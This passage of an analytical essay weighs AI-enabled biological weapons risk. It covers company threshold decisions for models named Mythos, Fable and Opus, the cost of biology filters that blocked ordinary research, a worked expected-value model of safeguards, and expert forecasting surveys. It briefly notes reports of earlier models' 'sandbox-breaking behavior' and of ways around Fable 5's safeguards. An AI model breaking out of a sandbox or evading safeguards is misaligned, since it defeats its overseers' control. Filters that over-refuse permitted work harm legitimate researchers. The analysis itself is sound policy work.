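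OpenAI also argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements might each look minor but add up. This is a good argument against comparing a model only with its predecessor. Five successive gains of 15 percent would double a success rate, and a trial the size of Active Site's would have almost no chance of detecting any one of them. But OpenAI would need a comparison with the internet alone to establish that the total had reached the threshold.

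Some coverage treated OpenAI's inability to rule out danger as a finding of danger. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is an example, although the article says "might raise". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, understood the decision as OpenAI had described it. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommends that other developers do the same. So at least one prominent biosecurity organization backs an approach that people usually associate with AI safety researchers. OpenAI later used the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

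### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 defines the two thresholds the company was using for chemical and biological weapons. (Fable, the public version, is the same model as Mythos with extra safeguards.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

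Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to assume the model had crossed the threshold for CB-1, but not for CB-2.

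The main evidence against that verdict came from an exercise in plant biology. Six teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had canceled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference and only luck separated the teams, two teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. The result would be less likely if specialists had kept a large advantage, so it is some evidence that they didn't, but six teams can't settle the question.

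Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos 5's weakness at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It still expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

An earlier wording of CB-2 might have covered that. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the threshold previously concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". Whatever the intention, it is easier to rule out that a model can replace a world-leading specialist than that it can help a competent team. How a threshold is defined can therefore matter as much as who has to prove what.

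The CB-2 verdict mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic added new biology safeguards to Fable 5 anyway and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

Later models received similar verdicts. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too, although the Sonnet model of May 2025 had needed no extra protection. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 abilities, which is firmer than treating it as if it did. No public laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models supports the firmer wording. Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the CB-2 verdict depends on labor-intensive tests run with people. The newest automated test for CB-2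 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

### The case against starting from the worst case

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that governments should not treat regulation as the first response to possible misuse, because such rules often rest on "fears and perceived vulnerabilities rather than empirical data". She adds that she doesn't consider AI benign.

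She says policies based on exaggerated threat assessments can keep people from using a new technology for medicine and industry, and can produce expensive programs that don't work. She cites several biosecurity projects that followed the September 11 attacks as examples of such programs, but doesn't name them. She also thinks that analysts who begin with a worst case tend to overlook the trouble real users have in following an AI's instructions.

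Before governments regulate, she would have the National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who use AI in their experiments to find out what AI can and can't do for them. In the meantime, she would strengthen export controls and add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Export controls make a secret program buy from many sources, so its equipment may not fit together. The threat of an inspection can make a program stop work or move its equipment, which harms the program especially when its materials are alive.

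Her argument is stronger against laws than against the decisions of 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI acted voluntarily and ASL-3 was meant to block a narrow set of requests. Her alternatives, such as inspections and export controls, can disrupt a government program but would do much less about a single person working in a university laboratory. The studies she wants would also take time. Companies would keep releasing models in the meantime, and she would have to say what they should do until the results came in.

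### What the safeguards cost researchers

Fable 5's safeguards were much broader than ASL-3's. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to a less capable Claude model, so users got worse answers than Fable could have given. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

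Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filters' rules, which cut biology blocks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Ordinary health and study questions then mostly got through, but the company said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic confirmed in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists would stay on the weaker Opus models while it set up an access program with the US government.

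By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, but organizations could apply for access to Mythos.

These figures count blocked requests but don't measure how much research the blocks delayed or prevented. They do support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concern that fear of misuse can hold back medical work, and they show that a company can loosen a safeguard within weeks when it proves too strict.

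### A worked example

Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 0.3 to 0.4 percent. This adds 0.001 × 100,000, or 100, expected deaths a year. Nobody could detect this increase in the historical record, because it amounts to one extra event every thousand years. A government that waited for demonstrated harm would never act on a risk of this size, although most governments would spend a lot to prevent 100 deaths a year. This is a strong argument for asking whether harm can be excluded.

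A critic can attack nearly every number in it. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| The example as stated, with a safeguard that removes all the added risk | 100 |
| The safeguard removes half of it | 50 |
| There is only a 10 percent chance that the model adds the risk | 10 |
| Both of the above | 5 |
| The model adds 0.001 percentage points, not 0.1 | 1 |
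| One such event in 100 kills 10 million people | 199 |

The added risk of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest assumption. No study has measured it, and an uplift trial alone can't establish it. Someone persuaded by the history of the weapons programs might put it at 0.001 points or less. But even a small chance of a much larger disaster can double the total. A critic would answer that acting on tiny chances of enormous losses could justify restricting almost any technology.

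The example also assumes that the safeguard works. ASL-3 aims to stop only those ways around the filters that would reliably yield long stretches of dangerous help. Anthropic describes the remaining CB-1 risk for the models of 2026 as "low but still not negligible". Safeguards can also be missing unintentionally. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months of contractors' conversations, and that Anthropic then downgraded an assessment it had published in February. Because the users were contractors and not the general public, the added danger was probably much smaller than the 133 million figure suggests. A user whom one company blocks can also try another company's model, in which case the safeguard removes only the risk from help that the other model can't give.

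The example leaves out the downsides of the safeguard. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by five weeks would lead to about 100 deaths, which would cancel the benefit in the first row of the table. If the safeguard prevented 5 deaths, a two-day delay would do the same.

Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected deaths per year if it does, e the share of those deaths that the safeguard prevents, and C the number of deaths per year that result from the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if p × e × L is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C / (e × L). If L is 100 and e is one half, a narrow filter that results in one death a year is worth having if p is above 2 percent, while a broad filter that results in 20 deaths a year is worth having only if p is above 40 percent.

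If the two readers who put p at 10 percent accepted these invented costs, both should want the narrow filter but not the broad one. Neither reader's cutoff, 95 percent or 5 percent, would be right as a general rule, because the right cutoff depends on the safeguard. This reasoning supports ASL-3 more clearly than it supports the original Fable 5 filters. Anthropic could defend the broader filters by arguing that Fable 5 is more dangerous than Opus 4 was, which would raise both p and L.

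### Models that a company can't take back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards after release. Righetti, writing for METR, therefore thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The company can also withdraw the model. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that US export controls temporarily cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 after an Amazon research report described ways around Fable 5's safeguards. According to HLTH, Anthropic restored access after working with Amazon and the authorities.

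The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

Suppose the model in the worked example does add 100 expected deaths a year, and a trial detects the danger after six months. If the company runs the model itself and can then remove the added risk, the expected loss is 50 deaths. If the weights are public and people keep using them for ten years, it is 1,000. The second figure is probably too high, since newer models would overtake the old one and the danger would no longer be due to that release. But an early mistake still causes far more expected deaths when the developer can't correct it.

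Waiting for demonstrated harm is easier to defend when a company can withdraw the model. For an open-weight release, the evidence would come too late to use, so a developer who waits for it has in effect accepted the risk. A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later, but people lose the benefits in the meantime. Those benefits can be large for biologists, because a model they run themselves can't suddenly be blocked the way Fable 5 was for its users.

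The distinction depends on the company keeping control of the weights. Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic could not take back a stolen model, so ASL-3 also limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, to give staff time to notice a theft before it is complete.

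## What surveyed experts and forecasters believe

The rule for weighing a safeguard requires a probability, and the worked examples so far have used invented ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that collects and scores predictions, has gathered actual estimates in two surveys of specialists and skilled generalists. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic is and how much AI changes that likelihood. Neither survey recruited AI safety researchers as a group, and the answers don't divide neatly between calm practitioners and worried AI safety researchers.

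### The 2025 survey

In the first survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Respondents then re-estimated the chance under each of 13 scenarios for what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised it about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

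Most of these experts were practitioners. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59 percent claimed expertise in both laboratory work and biosecurity. Some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the sample may lean toward people who already took the subject seriously. Even so, a group with this much laboratory experience associated a high score on a written test with a fivefold rise in risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practitioners dismiss benchmarks.

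The experts need not have thought that the ability the test measures would cause the whole increase. Passing the test by early 2026 would also mean that AI was improving faster than they expected, and some of them may have been reacting to that. Most thought such abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040, and their estimates roughly agree with this. The 0.3 percent should be an average over futures in which AI passes the test early and futures in which it doesn't. A 20 percent chance of passing early would account for the full 0.3 percent (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3), so the typical expert must have thought the chance was lower than that.

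The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the test by April 2025, earlier than the experts had predicted. The second survey, which began after August 2025, gives a reason to doubt that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5 percent. In that survey, 77 forecasters estimated the probability of a slightly broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was still 0.3 percent, and at least three-quarters said 1 percent or less.

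Several explanations are possible. The two samples may have had different views. Some respondents may have decided that the test was a poor guide to danger because AI had passed it so early. AI companies had also started to add safeguards to their strongest models, and the experts in the first survey thought safeguards would help a great deal.

The experts' median estimate rose to 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that AI companies kept model weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and that the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI had added.

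The worked example in the last section assumed that a model adds 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk. The increase in the experts' scenario is almost ten times as large, which makes the case for safeguards stronger. But the scenario describes an AI that helps novices far more than any laboratory trial has found, and part of the protection comes from DNA screening, which AI companies don't control.

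### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The second survey accompanied Active Site's trial. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
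| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the virologists and the superforecasters.

The virologists, who know laboratory work best, were furthest from the result. They expected more than four times as many novices to succeed with the internet alone as actually did. This is surprising because people with laboratory experience might be expected to know how much tacit knowledge the work takes. The survey doesn't establish the reason, but experienced scientists may forget how hard the basics were to learn, or they may have been picturing students in their own laboratories, who have someone to ask.

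Whether the virologists also expected more from AI depends on the measure. They forecast a gain of 10 percentage points and the superforecasters a gain of 8, but the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate while the virologists expected it to rise by a third. So the virologists thought novices were more capable to begin with and that AI would add proportionally less. (These ratios compare group medians, and the typical individual's ratio could be different.)

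The differences between the groups are based on few people. Parry and colleagues ran four statistical tests on these differences, and none reached the usual 5 percent threshold. The closest compared the virologists' forecast for the AI group with everyone else's (40 versus 20 percent, p = 0.065). Tests comparing the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p-values of 0.239 for the AI group and 0.727 for the group without AI.

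The researchers also checked their results by repeatedly drawing random (bootstrap) samples from their forecasters. In more than 75 percent of the samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest. The researchers call this ordering robust, which overstates the result, since it may have failed in up to a quarter of the samples. On the other hand, their tests compared averages, and a few extreme forecasts can hide a real difference between medians. The virologists probably expected more of novices than the superforecasters did, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

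### How the result changed their minds

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

That is a small change for forecasters whose median forecast for novices with AI had been five times too high. They may have been reluctant to change their minds, or they may have thought that novices' laboratory skill has only a modest effect on the risk. Their answers to questions about hypothetical results support the second explanation.

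Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded and only 5 percent of those with the internet alone did, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. These estimates are close to a straight line that starts at 0.2 percent and rises 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed. The line gives a risk of 0.3 percent at a 5 percent success rate, 0.7 at 25 percent and 1.2 at 50 percent.

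If that line is roughly right, about two-thirds of the risk that the typical forecaster saw at a 5 percent success rate did not depend on how well novices do in a laboratory. That risk would come from sources such as accidents, which the survey's definition includes, and people who already have training. The fit is rough because it uses group medians, but it helps explain why so many estimates did not change after a disappointing result for AI.

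Most respondents expected success on the trial's tasks to be strongly correlated with the ability to make a working virus over several months, but they saw a weaker link between success and outbreaks. These views are consistent with both the practitioners' argument that other obstacles remain and the AI safety argument that laboratory trials provide a useful warning.

The forecasters disagreed widely. In the first round, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. But the median expert and median generalist in the first survey gave similar answers, so knowing someone's profession would help little in predicting their estimate.

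The range of forecasts narrowed considerably in the second round. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from the trial and how much from people moving toward the group.

Most respondents still expected AI to become gradually more helpful to novices. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. Someone who trusts AI capability trends would find these numbers very low, and could point out that forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves.

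### An estimate from the AI side

Neither survey sampled AI safety researchers as a group, but one such researcher has published a detailed estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) calculates the chance that an individual or a very small group will start an epidemic. He wrote the paper at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, before the Active Site trial reported its results. He is also the senior author of that trial who emphasizes its warning signs.

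Righetti estimates the current risk at 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Without new safeguards, he thinks the risk would rise to 1 percent if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering to make a complex virus and could also help them draw up workable attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave median estimates of 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent with such an AI.

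The reviewers were a little less worried than Righetti, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty each side reported. His estimate for today is also lower than the 0.3 percent in the institute's surveys, though the two aren't directly comparable because the surveys also covered accidents and attacks by governments. Still, there is no sign here that Righetti, an AI safety researcher, starts from a much higher estimate than practitioners do.

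His model also includes the practitioners' point that few people want to attack. Among people able to make a virus, he assumes that about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.01 in a million people without science degrees. With the more capable AI, the number of people who could succeed grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, partly because most of the newly able people come from groups less likely to try.

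Righetti and Amodei both think AI could make biological attacks much more likely, but they disagree about who the likely attackers are. Amodei assumes that people with the ability to carry out such an attack are unusually unlikely to want to.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gives some evidence of what experts and forecasters believed before ChatGPT. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and spent months trying to persuade one another. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams wrote with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100.

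| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 0.8% | 3% |
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 1% | 0.85% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The biorisk experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every engineered threat in the table, and they expected the danger to grow soon. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1 percent of people into yearly rates. The experts' rate rises from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.35 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.05 percent. The experts forecast this rise before any uplift study of a chatbot was available to them.

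However, the sample was small and unusual. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialized in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Just seven answered the final questions about extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity, so each of those medians is a single person's answer. The organizers deliberately recruited some people who study existential risk, and about 42 percent of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety. Williams warns that the biorisk group doesn't represent the field.

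Some of its answers were also hard to reconcile. The median biorisk expert expected no bioweapon attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, but gave an 8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by then. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes, or may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

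The AI specialists in the tournament are harder to identify in the published results on biology. Every expert group, whether or not it specialized in the subject, rated biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post by the organizers, reports that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological risk. This suggests some of the disagreement over biology reflects a general tendency to expect disaster. The correlation can't show whether working on AI safety makes people more worried or worried people choose to work on AI safety.

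*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters discussed their disagreements over four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Whose forecasts have been accurate

The superforecasters came closest to the result of the Active Site trial, which may be a reason to prefer their lower estimates of risk, but they did badly at forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the eventual results on four AI benchmarks, while the domain experts gave 24.6 percent. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International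 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

The two records are compatible, because forecasters who expect little to change will do well when a trial finds no effect and badly when a technology advances quickly. Superforecasters may therefore be better at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory today than how capable the next models will be. But one trial and four benchmarks are too few to establish this, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions with known answers.

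Accuracy on those questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Parry and colleagues found something similar in the trial survey. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, initially put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, slightly below the full sample's 0.3 percent. After the results, their median fell to 0.10 percent. No group has a record that would justify simply adopting its estimate of a rare catastrophe.

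### Disagreement within biosecurity

Practitioners disagreed about these risks before chatbots existed. A 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar found that experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent, as Righetti notes. The question combined four very different weapons, so the result is of little use for estimating the biological risk alone. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, reviewed the survey and devoted a section to its "uses and abuses". Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that weighing the security risks of biological research first requires judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten the country. They described such assessments as "fraught with uncertainty".

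Righetti gives examples from other fields, including nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, in which experts used similar models and still reached very different conclusions. Some of the disagreement over AI and biology is probably of the same kind, and would exist even if biosecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers were a single community.

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours interviewed established biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers*, which it published about a year later. One called the idea that language models increase access to dangerous biotechnology "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone a bioterrorist, and found the current discussion "a little too alarmist". A third worried that chatbots would soon help attackers with questions they didn't know to ask. A fourth thought that work expected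 to take decades, such as designing new pathogens, might become feasible in months or years.

Four of the 12 published answers play down the risk from chatbots, at least as they were then. Yet the expert who dismissed it as science fiction was worried about AI tools that design biological sequences, because these tools could defeat the screening of DNA orders. Another of the four thought that AI applied to biology had increased the number of people who could create a threat. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives novices little uplift may still regard AI as a serious biological danger. The answers can't show how common each view is, since 80,000 Hours chose whom to interview, and some experts may have changed their minds since.

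Drew Endy's position in 2026 is similar. According to Enikos, he sees little added risk from today's chatbots but thinks this could change as developers build models specifically for biological research. He also welcomed Anthropic's monitoring of users for signs of dangerous intent. Katelyn Jetelina stresses that physical laboratory work will remain necessary, but she also worries about attempts at misuse. In the article that Portside republished, she describes the five cases Anthropic reported as people already trying to use AI to do harm, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

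These positions are hard to place on a single scale from calm to worried. Manheim told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". A skeptic and an alarmed reader may be talking about different tools, attackers or kinds of harm.

### People who don't fit on the AI side

Expertise in AI doesn't reliably make people worried either. The skeptical 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues came largely from AI researchers. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher's October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, criticizes both "AI doomers" and dismissive biologists. It describes two of those biologists, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, as AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses. The researcher argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and could help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't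 invent a wholly new one or provide the supplies to make it.

Some experts have also worked in both fields. Steph Guerra, a biologist by training, worked on biosecurity at the White House and then built the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. She describes both jobs in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND podcast episode about her work there. If a survey asked her to pick one community, her answer would reflect only part of what shaped her views.

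There are stronger signs that AI safety researchers are worried, but they come mostly from individual statements and company decisions. In Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, a Google DeepMind researcher says that information used to make a vaccine can also help make a bioweapon. An AI safety expert in the same article expects biology to have its own "Mythos" moment, referring to the Anthropic model known for finding software flaws. Reporters look for striking quotations, so these are poor evidence of what the typical researcher believes.

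The same caution applies to reports about practitioners. Hindustan Times wrote in May 2026 that biosecurity specialists had "grown more fearful in recent months". The forecasters who learned the trial's results had slightly lowered their median estimate, but they were a different group and answered earlier. Both accounts could be right because the models had improved in the meantime.
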